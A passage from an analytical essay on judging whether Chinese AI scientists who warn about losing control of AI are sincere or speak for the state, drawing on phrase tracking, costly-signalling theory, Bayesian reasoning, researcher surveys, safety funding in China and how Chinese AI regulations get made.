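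One of Wang's case studies tracks the call for an "integrated approach to development and security" through Chinese newspapers from 2002 to 2021. Party leaders at first resisted this call and later endorsed it. The Chinese name of CnAISDA echoes the phrase. Such a phrase shows that leaders see two goals in tension, but it does not show which one they would sacrifice if, for example, a safety test delayed a profitable model.

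Rebecca Arcesati was using this method when she noticed Xi's first known use of "loss of control" for AI, in July 2026. By Wang's criteria, one speech does not establish a *tifa*. Analysts would next check whether officials and party documents repeat the exact term, because expressing the same worry in other words would not count.

Critics and defenders of the method agree that analysts often apply it badly. Wang objects to drawing political conclusions from how often a word occurs in a single speech, because a phrase gets its importance from its place in party documents. Another common error is quoting half a formula. Deng Xiaoping's advice from the early 1990s is famous abroad for the words "hide our capabilities and bide our time", but the Asan Forum essay notes that the next four characters also told officials to "do something". Wang cites a 1975 CIA assessment that found this kind of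 analysis imprecise but often the only tool available. In 2018 Miller argued that the method's premises still held and that it could still reward patient readers.

Phrase tracking depends on the party's control over wording, so it works poorly for scientists' statements. Zhang Bo's remark that "we have already lost control", for example, carries no official authority. Tracking can still show who used a term first. If scientists used it for years before any leader did, they were not repeating an official phrase, and the leaders may have picked it up from them.

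### Checking words against actions

The Asan Forum essay sorts the public evidence on China's intentions into "what they say, what they build, and what they do". Its clearest example is Xi's 2015 pledge that China would not militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Satellite images soon showed that China had broken it. For AI, an analyst can check how much is spent on safety research, whether laboratories delay risky releases, and whether companies fulfil their published commitments.

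An analyst has to compare a speaker's words with things the speaker controls. Beijing's spending on AI safety is evidence about its priorities but poor evidence about Yao's beliefs, because he does not set the budget. The research at his own institute is more relevant to what he believes.

Actions need interpretation too. Some foreigners see China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of overseas construction, as a plan for strategic influence, but parts of it also give work to state companies with too little to build at home. The Chinese navy may want expensive ships partly because it competes with the air force for money. Similarly, a university may open an AI safety centre because it fears humans will lose control of AI, or simply because funding is available.

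Scobell and He warn particularly against inferring intentions from capabilities. American companies whose leaders warn of the danger of AI still build powerful models, yet some Americans take Chinese companies' powerful models as proof that nobody in China takes the danger seriously.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theory helps to explain why actions usually persuade more than words. Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing, so an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere speaker would find too expensive. Suppose that being believed is worth V to a speaker and that sending the signal costs C. The signal separates the two kinds of speaker when

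V ≥ C for a sincere speaker, and V < C for an insincere one.

If the second condition fails, both kinds send the signal and the listener learns nothing from it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for example by making a public threat or promise that their own citizens will punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs by spending in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands works because a sincere leader expects to follow through and avoid the penalty. Sunk costs are the same for sincere and insincere leaders, so they separate the two only if the sincere leader values the outcome more.

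Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) extended the list to four mechanisms, which Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The AI examples in the third column are theirs, and those in the last column are hypothetical.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | What it might look like in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only on breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test models | A laboratory director promises to withhold any model that fails a named test |
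| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | Testbeds and other test facilities | A university moves staff and computers from product research to safety |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres | A company lets outside inspectors examine each new model |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later actions can offset them | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | A company builds such models and later sells them to cautious customers |

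There is some evidence that politicians respond to these signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both of Fearon's types of signal affected the members' judgement of a leader's resolve, meaning willingness to see a confrontation through. But reassuring a rival is different from showing resolve. Signals that reassure tend to require large sacrifices even from an honest sender, and many won't want to make them.

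Signing a joint declaration usually carries little risk. A company executive who endorses mandatory shutdown of dangerous systems gives up nothing unless a government makes it law, and signatories face no obvious penalty if they change their minds. But the risk also depends on when someone gives a warning. Gao Wen and his co-authors wrote about catastrophe from self-improving machines in 2021, when few prominent Chinese scientists were doing so. They probably risked more of their reputations than a scientist who expresses the same worry now that Xi has mentioned loss of control.

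Cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for lying, can still be credible when the speaker and listener want the same outcome. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road can believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. If Chinese and American scientists both expect to suffer from an AI that nobody can control, they have a similar reason to describe the danger honestly. Their statements are more suspect where their interests differ, such as over who should slow down first. A Chinese warning that AI is dangerous may therefore deserve more trust than a Chinese proposal for dealing with the danger.

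Even a costly signal has limits. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two problems that would apply equally to promises from Beijing:

- **Power shift.** A penalty that looks large today may be trivial beside the gains from having a dominant AI system tomorrow. An aggressive government could therefore accept the penalty and wait.
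- **Type shift.** The theory assumes that a sender's intentions stay fixed. Governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds, especially when they gain power that nobody has held before.

Even if China made a sincere commitment to AI safety in 2026 and sacrificed a lot for it, that would be weak evidence of what its leadership would do if China were far ahead in AI in 2030.

CSET also points out that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently than governments do. A Chinese company that delays a model for commercial reasons could look more cautious than it is.

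### Asking people directly

Some analysts also talk to the scientists and the officials around them, in interviews or at Track II dialogues such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments.

In conversation, an analyst can ask a scientist who claims to fear loss of control how he thinks it would happen, what evidence would reassure him and which of his colleagues disagree. Someone who has only learned the vocabulary will probably struggle with at least the third question. Repeated meetings also let participants notice when someone's views change. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor 2024) reports that economists at the US Federal Reserve adjust their estimates of China's economy after hearing Chinese officials explain the context, even though official exchanges can be stilted or scripted.

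The main weakness is that readers usually cannot check the result. For instance, nobody else can find out which officials in Beijing were enthusiastic about the IDAIS declaration, or whether they were only being polite. The Chinese participants in such meetings also need someone's permission to attend, and foreigners who spend years building these relationships have reasons to think well of them. Victor adds that Chinese scholars acknowledge to their American counterparts self-censorship and a reluctance to give senior officials bad news. A scientist who admits this may be telling the truth in the meeting while the leadership hears something milder.

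### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps show how much a statement should count. Nobody has measured the quantities involved, so the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Take a Chinese scientist who either believes that AI may escape human control or says so only for foreign ears. An analyst with no other information might start at even odds, 1 to 1. The rule is:

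New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the scientist is sincere ÷ probability of the evidence if he is not)

Suppose a sincere scientist has a 60 per cent chance of giving a warning in Chinese to a domestic audience, and a scientist whose warnings are aimed at foreigners has a 20 per cent chance. The sincere scientist is three times as likely to give such a warning, so hearing one moves an analyst from even odds of sincerity to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

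Suppose instead that the analyst has only the scientist's signature on an English-language joint declaration. A sincere scientist might sign with probability 0.7 and an insincere one with probability 0.6. Both would be expected to sign, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.17, and the signature raises the chance of sincerity only from 50 to 54 per cent.

The absence of a domestic warning is also evidence. On the same numbers, a sincere scientist fails to give one with probability 0.4 and an insincere scientist with probability 0.8. If the analyst searches properly and finds nothing, the odds of sincerity fall to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. Collections of quotations leave out such silences, so someone who reads only the collections will keep raising their estimate and never lower it.

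Repeated warnings add less evidence than they seem to. A second domestic warning would raise the odds to 9 to 1 if it were independent of the first. But someone who has given a speech once is likely to give it again whatever he believes, so the likelihood ratio for the second speech is much closer to 1. Ten newspaper reports of the same speech add no further evidence.

Two reasonable people can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. A sceptic who starts with odds of 1 to 9 ends up at 1 to 3 after the domestic warning, while someone who starts at 9 to 1 reaches 27 to 1. They may also dispute the 0.2 probability that scientists with no real concern about AI would warn a Chinese audience. A critic might put it at 0.5, arguing that a competent influence campaign would include speeches at home to seem convincing. The domestic warning would then move even odds only to 1.2 to 1. The two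 sides would therefore benefit most from investigating how often such scientists give domestic warnings.

The calculation also treats sincerity and talk for foreigners as alternatives, which they need not be.

### What each reading predicts

Likewise, an observation is useful to the extent that the three readings lead an analyst to expect different things.

| Observation | Expert-view reading | State-signal reading | Positioning reading |
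|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Warnings at home and abroad, and in technical papers | Warnings wherever officials want people to hear them | Warnings mostly in English or at international meetings |
| Timing | After technical developments, sometimes years before leaders take up the subject | After leaders' speeches and party documents | During foreign debates or negotiations that China wants to influence |
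| Wording | Differs between speakers and describes how things could go wrong | Repeats official phrases | Borrows terms that foreign listeners like |
| Proposals | Include some limits that would hurt Chinese developers | Stay close to existing policy | Fall mainly on China's rivals |
| Disagreement among scientists | Common | Rare in public | Rare in front of foreigners |
| The speaker's own work | Moves towards safety research | Follows state funding | Changes little |
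| If the party turns against such warnings | Some speakers go quiet, and few say they were wrong | Warnings stop or reverse | Warnings continue abroad while they remain useful |

A statement's timing and the proposals in it are probably the best evidence for telling the readings apart. A scientist who raises a danger years before any leader mentions it is unlikely to be passing on an official message, and someone trying to slow America down would have no obvious reason to propose restrictions on Chinese companies. The audience is mainly useful as evidence against the positioning reading, since sincere scientists and official messengers would both address Chinese audiences.

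Several observations are weaker evidence than they seem because they fit more than one reading. A sincere Chinese scientist may fall silent when the political mood changes, just as an official messenger would. Agreement among scientists could come from central direction or from good evidence. The readings can also be true at different times. If scientists persuade the leadership that AI is dangerous, their early warnings will fit the expert-view reading, and their later ones, in officially approved language, will fit the state-signal reading, even though the scientists have not changed their minds.

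### Learning or adaptation: the case of arms control

Foreign analysts faced a similar problem in the 1990s over nuclear weapons. China had long kept its distance from arms control, but it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and a growing community of Chinese specialists could discuss the subject in the same terms as their Western colleagues. In 1996 the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston published "Learning Versus Adaptation", a study of what had changed, in *The China Journal*.

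Johnston used "learning" to mean a change in basic beliefs about security, such as a new conviction that restraint makes China itself safer. He used "adaptation" to mean new behaviour and language that served old aims, adopted because staying outside the treaties had become more damaging. A government that had learned and one that had adapted could send equally fluent experts to the same conference and sign the same treaty. They would differ over whether to sign agreements that limited their own power when there was little outside pressure to do so.

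Johnston concluded that adaptation explained most of the change in Chinese policy. More hopeful observers at the time cited China's accession to the treaty as evidence that discussions with American experts had influenced thinking in Beijing. A much later War on the Rocks essay reviewed a decade of Chinese assessments and found that the country's strategists still generally saw arms control "through a strongly realpolitik prism", meaning as part of a struggle for power. That supports Johnston's caution, but it describes the strategists as a group, and some individuals may have changed their minds.

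The comparison with nuclear arms control suggests that speaking fluently about AI safety is weak evidence of belief, and that a few convinced experts can coexist with a government that has adapted without being convinced. But a nuclear treaty limits weapons that a country may want to use against a rival, whereas an AI that escapes control also threatens its own developers, so even a leadership that thinks only about power has a selfish reason to take the AI scientists' warning seriously.

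### Fewer sources to read

All of these methods require access to Chinese texts and people, and that access has shrunk. Victor, a former senior China analyst at the US Defense Department, interviewed specialists in government, universities, the media and business for his 2024 article. They remembered the 2000s and early 2010s as the best period for public information on China. Victor also cites the historian Odd Arne Westad, who judged in 2023 that it was harder to gain insight into decisions in Beijing than at any time in the previous fifty years.

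Losing access to Chinese sources affects some methods more than others. In 2023 foreign subscribers lost some or all of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an archive of thousands of academic journals, theses and conference proceedings. The operators restored some of that access in 2024. Analysts need such an archive to check whether a scientist's warnings match his Chinese publications. When the government withholds documents, analysts also have less material for tracking phrases and checking statements against spending. The German think tank MERICS found that ministries published 88 per cent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 per cent in 2022. The unpublished documents included a five-year plan on science and innovation.

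Candid online discussion has moved from Weibo, where anyone could read it, to private conversations on WeChat. This makes it harder to find out what Chinese researchers say about AI risk outside speeches.

Direct contact has suffered most. Since 2016 Chinese academics have needed their university's approval for overseas trips and collaborations, and in 2020 universities began applying the rule to online events held by international organisations. Universities therefore increasingly filter which Chinese scientists foreigners meet. Those scientists may also know less than before, because Xi has moved decisions into a smaller circle, leaving academics and officials with less insight into leaders' thinking. Only about 700 American students went to China in 2023, compared with 15,000 a year in the early 2010s, so fewer future analysts will have Chinese acquaintances to ask.

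Tighter control has one advantage for analysts. Victor observes that when the party decides what the media may print, the content closely follows the party's preferences and can reveal a change of policy. Wang likewise thinks official propaganda has become a stronger signal under Xi. Foreigners may therefore find it easier to follow the leadership's public position on AI while learning less about what individual scientists think.

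Analysts can also damage their own sources. In 2023 two Washington think tanks cited Chinese public documents in studies of security risks, and Beijing then restricted access to the sources. Fellow China analysts criticised the think tanks, though few wanted to change the rules for citation. Anyone who translates a little-known Chinese talk about AI takes a similar risk. Later speakers at that conference may know that foreigners are listening, which would make their talks weaker evidence of what scientists say to each other within China.

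## Do the scientists believe what they say?

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese scientists who say they fear AI are sincere, at least for the best-known ones. There is much weaker evidence that most Chinese AI scientists agree with them, or that this concern changes what Chinese laboratories do. People who ask whether Chinese scientists really fear AI often treat these three claims as one, but a sincere scientist may have few allies, and worried researchers may work for laboratories that spend almost nothing on safety.

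### What they tell Chinese audiences

Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo have all warned about AI in talks or articles for Chinese audiences. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects their remarks and argues that the remarks were very unlikely to be meant to fool foreigners, since they have mainly influenced Chinese public opinion.

Huang's record goes back furthest. In 2015 he wrote about the possibility of a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain, and gave machines' potential to improve themselves as one reason to expect it. He was mostly hopeful, but conceded that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". This was eight years before the first joint declaration and eleven years before Xi Jinping's first known use of "loss of control" for AI. Huang may have taken the idea from Western writers, but there was no official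 line yet for him to follow.

He has returned to the subject many times since. He still expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can, in about 2045. He also signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In a 2025 interview he claimed that this letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible because the company had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview he said that the right response to AI risk was to speed up work on defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting a spear. That is hard to reconcile with his support for a pause, which he did not withdraw. He sounds like someone thinking aloud, since an official trying to send a message would probably have been more consistent.

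Zhang Bo came to AI safety through the defects of existing systems. He divides AI into three generations. The first used hand-written rules and was too rigid. The second learns from data but is unreliable and hard to explain or control. He hopes a third will combine the strengths of both. He also sees a conflict between intelligence and obedience, because a machine needs some freedom to act intelligently. This led him to the familiar warning that "if the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them". Zhang's stake in an AI security company gives him a reason to stress such problems, but his argument follows from his technical work.

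The essay's author suspects that some Chinese experts discuss AI safety mainly to join a global class of farsighted technologists, and that this is most likely when their interest is recent and shallow. Zhou began to speak publicly about safety only recently, but he says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, and he runs a laboratory that does a lot of safety research.

Some participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have also discussed the subject at home. In March 2024, a Chinese non-profit called The Intellectual hosted a panel whose members had all attended the Dialogues' Beijing meeting that month. According to ChinaTalk, they discussed whether developers should devote more resources to safety, and also talked about jobs, open-source models and the state of China's AI industry.

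### Zeng Yi's signatures

Foreigners know Zeng Yi mainly from statements addressed to them, so comparing what he tells Chinese and foreign audiences is less useful in his case. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Huang, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That May he signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

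Zeng also told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that there was a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that giving a superintelligence a reason to protect people might take decades. The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, published the text of his briefing. MIRI quotes him as saying, on the panel with Senator Sanders in April 2026, that scientists had neither the evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence from causing catastrophe.

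Zeng has said much the same thing for three years, to campaigners, diplomats and an American politician. This consistency is only moderate evidence of sincerity. He directs centres that work on AI ethics and long-term risk, and someone with that job would probably keep giving the same warning even if he had begun to doubt it. His signature on the pause letter is also ambiguous, because OpenAI was far ahead of Chinese developers in March 2023 and a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held them back very little.

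Zeng's surveys are better evidence. Within days of the letter's release, his two centres asked people in China what they thought of it. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports that only about a third of respondents supported a pause of any kind, although Zeng himself had publicly asked for one. Someone who wanted foreigners to believe that China shared his fears would have done better to withhold that figure. But the paper also included a more flattering result, that 91 per cent wanted mandatory ethics and safety rules for large models used in public-facing services.

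### Are they telling Westerners what they want to hear?

People who know Chinese research from the inside have objected that a sentence about the dangers of AI could be a stock phrase that Chinese scientists include because foreign editors expect it, like a declaration of no conflicts of interest. Some add that their colleagues show only a mild, passing interest in AI risk. Others with experience of China disagree. One cites an interview about AI safety in a Chinese magazine, which had more than 100,000 views and drew only friendly comments. Both sides rely on personal testimony. The sceptics may happen to have indifferent colleagues, and people who comment on an interview about AI safety are probably more interested in the subject than most.

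A contributor to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* gives similar testimony from the unofficial talks between the two countries, and reports personally observing that many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns about where AI is heading. The talks covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. But people who join such talks are likely to be worried already, or at least willing to sound worried.

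What the scientists write is more useful, because readers can compare it with Western work. There is certainly some borrowing. Zhou is known for the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. On a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, progress would then follow a line at 45 degrees. He introduced it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar graph, and the essay on Chinese scientists suggests that this influenced him. (The law is hard to apply, since the angle depends on the units and nobody has agreed on a unit of safety.)

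But scientists everywhere borrow ideas they find convincing, so borrowing does not show that Zhou is insincere. These scientists also say things that Western safety researchers would be unlikely to applaud, which is more telling. Huang has called AGI a "guardian" of human civilisation that will help people overcome the limits of their bodies, and has imagined it expanding into space while humans stay behind to watch over the earth. In 2022 Zhang dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons, a risk that many Western researchers take very seriously.

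The 2021 paper on AGI that Huang wrote with six colleagues does not look like an attempt to please foreign experts, whose proposals they could have copied more neatly. They sort the dangers into models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness", which roughly matches earlier Western classifications, but their remedies are stranger. They propose evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best, as a feasible way to give machines human values. In the next paragraph they say that doing so would be extremely difficult and that the only way is to emulate a whole human brain.

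### How many of their colleagues agree?

In September 2026 *The New York Times* published a report by Lily Kuo on Chinese scepticism about American warnings, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Kuo quoted, among others, Jie Cai, who studies AI safety and human-computer interaction at Tsinghua. According to a Russian summary, Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, Cai said that people in the industry often ignore discussions of catastrophic risk and concentrate on capabilities and innovation. His account is more credible because he has no obvious reason to play down interest in his own field. According to another summary, Vedomosti's *NYT* (2026), he also said that many specialists think AI is still at an early stage.

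This could mean that Cai's colleagues disagree with Huang and Zeng mainly about timing. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), an opinion article, describes a similar attitude in Chinese companies. They are working on AI that improves AI, but they expect any runaway progress to be a long way off because they have less computing power than their American rivals. An engineer can accept that a superintelligence would be dangerous and still see no reason to think about it yet.

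Kuo's report also includes a cultural explanation. Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, cites the traditional idea of the unity of heaven and humanity, in which people and everything they make belong to nature. On this view, people see technology as a companion and are less inclined to expect it to harm its makers. The tendency may be real, but Huang, Zeng and Zhang still worry.

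Surveys could in principle show how typical these scientists are. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey conducted two years earlier, before ChatGPT. It defines "strong AI" as AI at or above the human level. The team posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it among WeChat contacts. It also invited experts through professional societies and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), with some help from Huang. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) polled students at Tsinghua and Peking University, who may become influential but are not yet researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) offers an international comparison, based on an email survey of researchers around the world who had recently posted papers on AI.

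| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2021 | 1,032 people in China, about 300 of them AI scholars or developers | Does strong AI pose an existential risk? Should people develop it? | 68% said it does; 77% said they should |
| May–July 2021 | Experts with academic honours, 63 of the people above | The same | 72% and 79% |
| April 2023 | 566 people in China, from AI and other fields | Should laboratories pause training beyond GPT-4 for six months? | 33% supported this or a wider pause; 31% opposed it; 30% thought it would not work |
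| April 2024 | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University | Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed; 64% disagreed |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers worldwide; 8% of those who named a country worked in China | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |

None of these surveys used a representative sample of Chinese AI researchers, and their results seem to conflict. In 2021, more than two-thirds of respondents saw an existential risk, but in 2024 only about one in six students did.

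Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI as though it already existed, so a respondent could call it dangerous while expecting it in a hundred years. Their respondents most often chose 2050 as its arrival date, followed by "after 2120". Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were, which also depends on how likely and how near the danger seems.

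Recruitment matters as well. People who cared about AI risk were probably more likely to open the questionnaire that Zeng's centre shared on WeChat. Corvino and Li advertised on forums open only to current students and paid each respondent a few yuan, so students with no interest in the subject had a reason to answer. But students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and some may have doubted that the survey was anonymous. Corvino and Li thought that the questions on regulation and on cooperation with America had political implications, though the question about extinction is less sensitive.

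A small calculation helps with the 2021 results. If 72 per cent of the honoured experts saw an existential risk and 79 per cent wanted to develop strong AI anyway, the two groups must overlap by at least

72 + 79 − 100 = 51 per cent,

assuming that nearly everyone answered both questions. So about half of these experts, or more, thought that strong AI could threaten humanity's existence and that people should build it. That resembles Huang's position, and it means that agreeing with him about the danger does not imply wanting to slow down.

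The 2023 survey is the only one of the four with separate figures for Chinese people who work on large models. About 46 per cent of them opposed the pause, compared with 31 per cent of all respondents, but 81 per cent of them supported mandatory safety and ethics rules. Their opposition is not surprising, because they had the most to lose from a pause. The percentages are consistent with a group of 70 people, which would be too few to support firm conclusions about the whole industry.

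O'Donovan and colleagues show that low alarm is not unique to China. Only 3 per cent of their respondents were most worried about existential risk, and another 4 per cent named the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation were each named more often. The survey was only in English, and they give no separate result for the roughly 300 respondents who worked in China. But Western scientists who sign warnings about extinction also seem to be unusual in what worries them most, so Huang and Zeng's unusual concerns are no sign that either is insincere.

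Asking for a single greatest worry hides people's other worries, though. When Corvino and Li asked students to rank the possible causes of human extinction, AI came last. When they asked the same students to rank the risks of AI, existential risk got the second-most first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy. Depending on which result they knew, an observer could describe these students as complacent or fairly worried.

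The surveys are therefore consistent with a large minority of researchers being worried, or perhaps with a majority thinking that advanced AI would be dangerous but is still far away. They do not support the claim that most Chinese AI scientists want to slow down.

### Why are there so few safety researchers?

Some observers take the small number of Chinese AI safety researchers as evidence that hardly anyone cares. In October 2026, ChinaTalk published a different explanation by an author who had lived in Beijing. The author had met many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could not find jobs in the field. The author thinks the main obstacle is money, and that Chinese law makes it hard to raise.

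China has 539 billionaires by *Forbes*'s count, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable field. But the Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The law also encourages donors to support causes the state already approves of. In 2023 health received 37 per cent of Chinese donations, education 25 per cent and scientific research about 10 per cent. Total giving was roughly $21 billion, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

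Foreign donors face a separate law, also passed in 2016. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but in the years after the law came to get the same share from Chinese sources. American foundations that fund AI safety research at home therefore cannot simply do the same in China. The author estimates that Western philanthropists give the field between $250 million and $600 million a year, while independent groups in China have almost no funding.

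State-backed institutions therefore do most of the work, but they have other priorities and few positions. A young American can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor a leading company considers important. A Chinese graduate with the same idea would usually have to pursue it in an underfunded doctorate or as a hobby.

This makes a small number of researchers weaker evidence of little concern. If a country had fifty jobs in AI safety, an observer would count about fifty researchers whether a hundred graduates wanted those jobs or ten thousand did. Some of the personal testimony also supports this. The sceptics' colleagues, who showed little concern about AI risk, said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well.

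However, the evidence that there are many frustrated researchers comes mostly from one person's acquaintances, and someone who writes about AI safety will meet more such researchers than most people do. The laws also restrict charities, not companies or state laboratories that hire safety researchers with their own money, so if these employers hire few, charity law cannot be the reason.

### What the laboratories do

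Zhou directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is well funded enough to run a dedicated safety programme and produces about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. The laboratory also develops its own family of models, so Zhou is supporting both safety and capability, the two axes of his 45-degree line.

The research is mixed evidence of sincerity. Zhou says he wants to build safety into models from the start, and has pointed to a project called SafeWork as his main effort. Researchers trained its key model, SafeWork-R1, on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then rewarded it for answers that could be checked automatically. The essay on Chinese scientists finds no obvious fundamental difference between this and the usual way of training leading models. Other SafeWork projects deal with faulty code, invented facts and computing efficiency,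 which have less to do with losing control of AI. But the essay also credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is expensive work for someone who is only pretending to care.

Companies have published less. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading AI firms reported the results of any safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. The other five may have run tests without publishing them. Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so a company that does is acting voluntarily or preparing for future rules. The academics who give the warnings mostly do not run these companies, so the companies' silence is weak evidence about whether the academics are sincere.

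Huang's sincerity is harder to judge. He has called for as much investment in responding to AI's risks as in developing AI, though he doubted that this was achievable. Yet BAAI, where he is chairman and used to be president, has not produced much safety research. His funders may want models instead, or he may have other priorities for the budget. To tell which, outsiders would need to know whether he asked for more safety researchers and was turned down, or never asked.

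## Do the statements speak for the Chinese state?

Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi could mean every word of their warnings and still be speaking for the Chinese state, if officials gave them a platform because their views suited the leadership. Western readers who suspect this seldom have evidence about a particular speech. They usually reason from the speaker's job, as Representative Harrigan did when he pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party. Set out in steps, the argument is:

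1. These scientists hold posts that the party-state can take away.
2. People in such posts do not publicly go against the party-state's wishes.
3. Therefore their warnings express the party-state's view.

The first premise is true of almost all of them. The second is roughly true, though it holds better for subjects such as Taiwan than for those on which officials are undecided. But together they show only that the party-state does not object to the warnings strongly enough to stop them. The conclusion follows only if the party-state also agrees with whatever it lets its employees say, an assumption that people who make this argument rarely state.

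Gao Wen's recent remarks make it hard to accept the premise that these scientists speak for the state. Gao co-wrote the 2021 paper on catastrophe from self-improving machines. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and belongs to a national committee that advises on AI strategy. In the autumn of 2026, after American executives had called for a slower pace, he told a forum in Hong Kong that development was the main thing and that fears should not lead to restrictions on it, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by the Russian news site Sia.ru. Zeng, who also works for the state, thinks safety should come first. These positions conflict, so they cannot both be the party-state's view. Beijing may want both opinions heard, but then observers cannot learn its own opinion from either man.

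Gao made an exception for systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and would restrict those. So he still seems to worry about something like the danger he described in 2021, and to disagree with Zeng mainly about how much to give up to avoid it. He had publicly disagreed with other senior advisers before. Sheehan reports that at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2024, Gao called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

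### Permission, promotion and instruction

Officials can help publicize a statement without dictating it. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng and one of its own commentators, Peng Fei. The next month *China Daily*'s *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried English excerpts from Zeng's interview with Peng. The headline ended "Better slow than sorry", and the editors noted that the views were not necessarily those of the newspaper.

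Editors at the *People's Daily* gave Zeng space and a staff member to talk to, so at least some people in the party's media thought his warning was worth reading. China Daily's editors also promoted the warning, but with a note declining to endorse it. Such disclaimers are routine, but a government could also use one to keep a message deniable, so the note is not strong evidence either way. Seven months later, however, China Daily dismissed American calls for a slower pace as a ploy. If everything it published were Beijing's opinion, Beijing would have switched from favouring caution in February to opposing it in September.

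Zeng's words are evidence about Zeng, who had been saying much the same to foreigners since 2023, while the decision to print them is separate evidence about the editors and the officials who supervise them. To interpret that decision, an analyst would need to know how much space the same newspapers gave to people like Gao. Promoting Zeng and ignoring Gao would suggest an official preference, while promoting both would suggest that the party had left the question open.

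If officials were telling scientists what to say, several scientists might start using the same unusual phrase within days of a party document, or drop a subject at the same time. The warnings described so far don't show this pattern. Zhang Bo worries about machines with "subjective consciousness", Huang wrote of angels and devils, and Yao predicts deception. Officials may have told one of them what to say on some occasion, but the variety makes it unlikely that they were all following the same instructions.

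### Influence from experts to officials

There is a rival account in which influence runs mostly the other way, and scientists warn in public partly because they hope to change official policy. Its best support comes from Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. He worked backwards from finished regulations, taking their terms and requirements and looking for the people who had used them first. He describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

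- **Events.** Something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, and creates a problem.
- **Xi and party ideology.** Xi Jinping's priorities and the party's way of seeing the world determine what sort of problem it is and which solutions are unacceptable.
- **The world of ideas.** Scholars, AI scientists, journalists and companies argue about what to do.
- **The bureaucracy.** Ministries and party bodies compete with one another and turn some of the ideas into rules.

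Proposals move both up and down through these layers. In 2017, for example, the party began to worry that it would lose control of the news to recommendation algorithms. While officials were working on rules, academics and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous schedules, and the final regulation included protections for workers. Companies can influence the wording too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, popularised "deep synthesis" as a neutral name for the technology behind deepfakes, and regulators adopted it.

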